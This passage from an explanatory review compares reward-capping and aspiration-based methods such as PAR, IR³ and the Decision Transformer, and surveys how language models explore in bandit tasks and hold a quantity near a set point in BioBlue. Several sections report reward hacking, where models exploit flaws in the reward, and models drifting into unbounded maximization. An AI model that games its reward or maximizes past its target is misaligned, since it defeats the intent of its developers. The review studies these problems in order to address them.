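| Unshaped | No change | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clip | Cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| WARM | Uses an average of several reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Minmax | Rescales scores to lie between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
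| PAR | Levels off above the reference score | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the unshaped reward made the model much worse, while training with PAR improved it. Clip probably failed because its ceiling depends on the running average of the scores. The ceiling rises with the model's scores, so the model never reaches a level where more reward has no effect.

It is less clear that a fixed level explains why the successful methods work. Minmax has no such level but did almost as well as PAR. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the drift coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, without changing the reward, lowered the score and improved the responses. Several of these methods may help simply because they weaken the optimization. The unshaped run was also easy to beat because its drift coefficient was only 0.005.

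In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the unshaped reward on four models.

| Model | Unshaped reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Quality declined after about 10,000 steps | Quality kept improving |
| Gemma2-9B | Win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps | Stable throughout |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapsed between about 2,600 and 4,200 steps | Win rate stayed above 60% |
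| Qwen3-4B-Base | Improved gradually | Improved gradually |

These results come from training with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to predict future reward. PAR helps partly by preventing very large rewards, which make this network's predictions unstable. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which doesn't use such a network.

PAR did not measurably reduce quality, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Two of the authors also judged 200 pairs of responses and preferred the model trained with PAR in 70% and 71.5% of them, counting ties as half. The figure from GPT-5-nano, the automatic judge in these experiments, was 68.5% for the same pairs.

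*IR³* (2026) puts a ceiling on only part of the reward. It splits what a trained model appears to be pursuing into a legitimate component and a component that reflects reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward. One of its four proposed remedies maximizes the legitimate component while keeping the average of the hacking component below a limit. The penalty on hacking increases when the average is above the limit and decreases when it is below. Like SITAlign, this method maximizes the main quantity and satisfices on the secondary one. It requires the split to be right, because it will maximize any hacking misclassified as legitimate reward.

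No developer appears to have reported training a frontier model towards an aspiration level. Developers publish few details of their reward functions, so some may use capped or saturating rewards without saying so. Fu and colleagues tested models with up to nine billion parameters, and only on dialogue, not on reasoning or tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

### Asking for a particular return

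A designer can also train a model to take the desired return as an input. Lili Chen and colleagues did this in 2021 with the Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of network as language models but predicts actions instead of words. It learns from recorded episodes in which each step is labeled with the total reward the agent collected from then on, and the network learns which actions tend to follow which labels. The designer then enters a desired return, and the network picks actions that would typically lead to it. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the remaining target.

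Like a SatisfIA agent, the network aims for the requested return rather than the highest one. But researchers have mostly requested high returns to get good performance, which turns the method into an attempt at maximizing.

The method doesn't separate the effect of luck from the effect of the chosen action. Suppose action A gives a reward of either 10 or 0 with equal probability, while action B always gives 5. Every recorded episode with a return of 10 or 0 used A, so a network given either number as its target chooses A. Given a target of 5, it chooses B. Its average return is 5 in all three cases, although the target changes the risk. Paster, McIlraith and Ba described this problem in 2022. The rule of subtracting each reward from the target has the other weakness that Dumas pointed out, because it can't offset a lucky outcome in one episode with a lower total in another.

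When the outcomes of actions are predictable, the method can work well. In all of Chen and colleagues' tests, achieved returns rose with requested returns, and the two matched almost perfectly in Pong and two simulated robot tasks. However, in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), Tanaka and colleagues later found that the requested return often had little influence on the actions, because the network gave it too little weight compared with its other inputs. They changed the network so that its choices depended more on the request, which brought achieved returns closer to requested ones. They suggest this could be used, for example, to create video game opponents that play at a chosen skill level.

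These are small networks for games and simulated robots. In 2023, NVIDIA researchers applied a related idea to language models with SteerLM, which lets users request values for response attributes such as quality, humor and toxicity. Such a request sets a target for a single response, while an agent's return depends on a long series of actions and on events outside its control.

### Exploration by language models

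Language models could also use satisficing to decide how long to explore, as smaller networks have done. Arumugam and Griffiths came close to this when they had language models carry out posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. One of their tasks was a five-armed bandit in which one arm paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. They gave GPT-4o its initial beliefs in words and ran 20 trials of 100 rounds each.

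The results depended heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. At temperatures up to 1, the model that was supposed to draw a plausible world often favored the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent was closer to a greedy learner than to Thompson sampling. At a temperature of 1.2, its samples varied more, and it had lower standard regret than ordinary Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Griffiths expect that the low-temperature versions would have linear regret in longer runs.

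A harder task was a shortened version of RiverSwim, in which an agent moves between three positions in a river. Swimming downstream from the start earns 0.005, and reaching the far end upstream earns 1, but attempts to swim upstream succeed only 35% of the time. With GPT-4o, the agent failed to keep track of what it had learned about each action. With o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, the agent's regret was about the same as that of conventional posterior sampling. In a longer river, o1-mini also had trouble planning.

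Two other designs for language model agents often settled for the small reward. Reflexion, in which a model writes advice to itself after each episode, stopped trying to swim upstream after its early attempts failed. The other design, which shows the model its previous episodes and lets it choose, settled for the small reward in 60% of trials and found the best policy in just over a quarter. Both accepted a two-hundredth of the available reward because they had explored too little to find the rest, not because they had an aspiration level of 0.005.

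Arumugam and Griffiths also tested their agent on three tasks described in words:

- **Combination lock.** The agent had eight attempts to find one of 720 codes and learned after each digit whether it was in the right place. It had lower regret than the other language model agents.
- **Wordle.** The agent had six attempts to find a five-letter word. With GPT-4o, it did at least about as well as the best of the other designs did with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.
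- **Customer service.** The agent had 20 turns to solve a technical problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. It clearly beat the other designs only when its initial list of possible causes was sure to include the right one.

In all the published tests, the goal is to find the best policy. A satisficing version would need only the small change that turns Thompson sampling into satisficing Thompson sampling. It would help most in a task like customer service, where many solutions might be good enough. In the combination lock, only one code earns the reward, so a tolerance wouldn't shorten the search.

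Other research on language models and bandits also concentrates on finding the best arm. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews over 100 papers and divides a bandit system into six components. The first is the objective of minimizing regret, typically measured against the best arm or policy.

### When a model settles early

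*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 behave in bandit tasks when no algorithm directs them. The models were told to maximize their total reward, either by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success or by finding out which arm that was. They often committed early to an inferior arm under the first instruction and explored more effectively under the second, where GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four. GPT-4 also did about as well as the standard algorithms when two arms' probabilities of success differed by at least 0.4, but not when they differed by 0.2.

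A model that stays on a mediocre arm may be satisficing, or it may have stopped exploring. Shinriki and colleagues define satisficing as behavior organized around an aspiration level, which suggests testing whether the model's choices change with the level. Suppose a model has settled on the 0.6 arm in the earlier example with means of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. If it is told that an arm is good enough when it pays out at least half the time, a satisficer can stay there. If the threshold is 70%, a satisficer should move to the 0.8 arm. A model that stays on the 0.6 arm in both cases is not responding to the level. Sasso and colleagues gave no level and asked for the maximum in both of their instructions, so the models that settled early were failing at the task.

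Older models also had trouble interpreting results they were given. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a complete record of five arms, so that they had no need to explore, and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially when the record was long or the averages were close, while GPT-5-mini was right every time. Early commitment in the older models may therefore be partly due to errors in calculating averages. Such errors would also make a model unreliable at judging whether an arm meets an aspiration level.

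Newer models still have trouble choosing what to try. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, during which some buttons may be unavailable, and then names the biased one. An ideal player succeeds 67.8% of the time. The 50 human participants averaged about 61%, and GPT-5 mini, one of the best models, did about as well.

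Eight of the models could answer with either little or extended reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced the success lost to wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the loss from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points. Every model lost more from uninformative presses than the average human did. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The task can't test whether a model satisfices, because the number of rounds is fixed and the player can't stop once it is sure enough. But the results show that a current model can explore poorly for reasons unrelated to being satisfied.

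In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) gave models only verbal feedback on whether each pull of a machine had earned a token. They report that the models tended to pick a machine at random and then stick with it. Qwen3-4B chose the best machine 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.4% for Phi-2.

These figures deserve little weight. Random choice should be right half the time in a task with two machines, but its reported rate is 31.8%, about what one would expect from averaging over tasks with two to five machines. Lim and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B earned 11,150 tokens in 500 runs of 25 rounds, but a machine that pays out 65% of the time would give only about 8,125. The reward figure appears to count choices of the best machine instead of tokens. If so, Qwen3-4B was good at finding that machine, while Llama-3.1-8B did no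 better than chance and showed little sign of learning.

### Holding a quantity at a set point

A more direct test is to give the model a target and check whether it stays there. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues did this in 2025 with BioBlue, a set of simple text simulations based on biology and economics. In some of them, the model has to keep a quantity close to a set point, as an animal does with its body temperature or food intake. Too much is as bad as too little, so a model that keeps increasing the quantity fails.

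The models often did well at first, which suggests that they understood the instructions. But in some longer runs they began to increase the quantity without limit, and they usually didn't recover. When they had several quantities to balance, they tended to focus on one and neglect the others. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the models weren't merely losing track of the task, because their mistakes resembled the behavior of an agent that maximizes a single quantity. Another possible explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier output, so a few increases in a row make another more likely. However, a model that only repeats itself should be just as likely to get stuck on decreases as on increases.

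The tests point to a weakness of stating an aspiration level only in a prompt. A language model has to keep following an instruction that may be thousands of words back in its context, whereas SAT-UCB and the SatisfIA planner apply the level in their code at every step. The tests used models available in 2025, and newer ones may keep to a target for longer.
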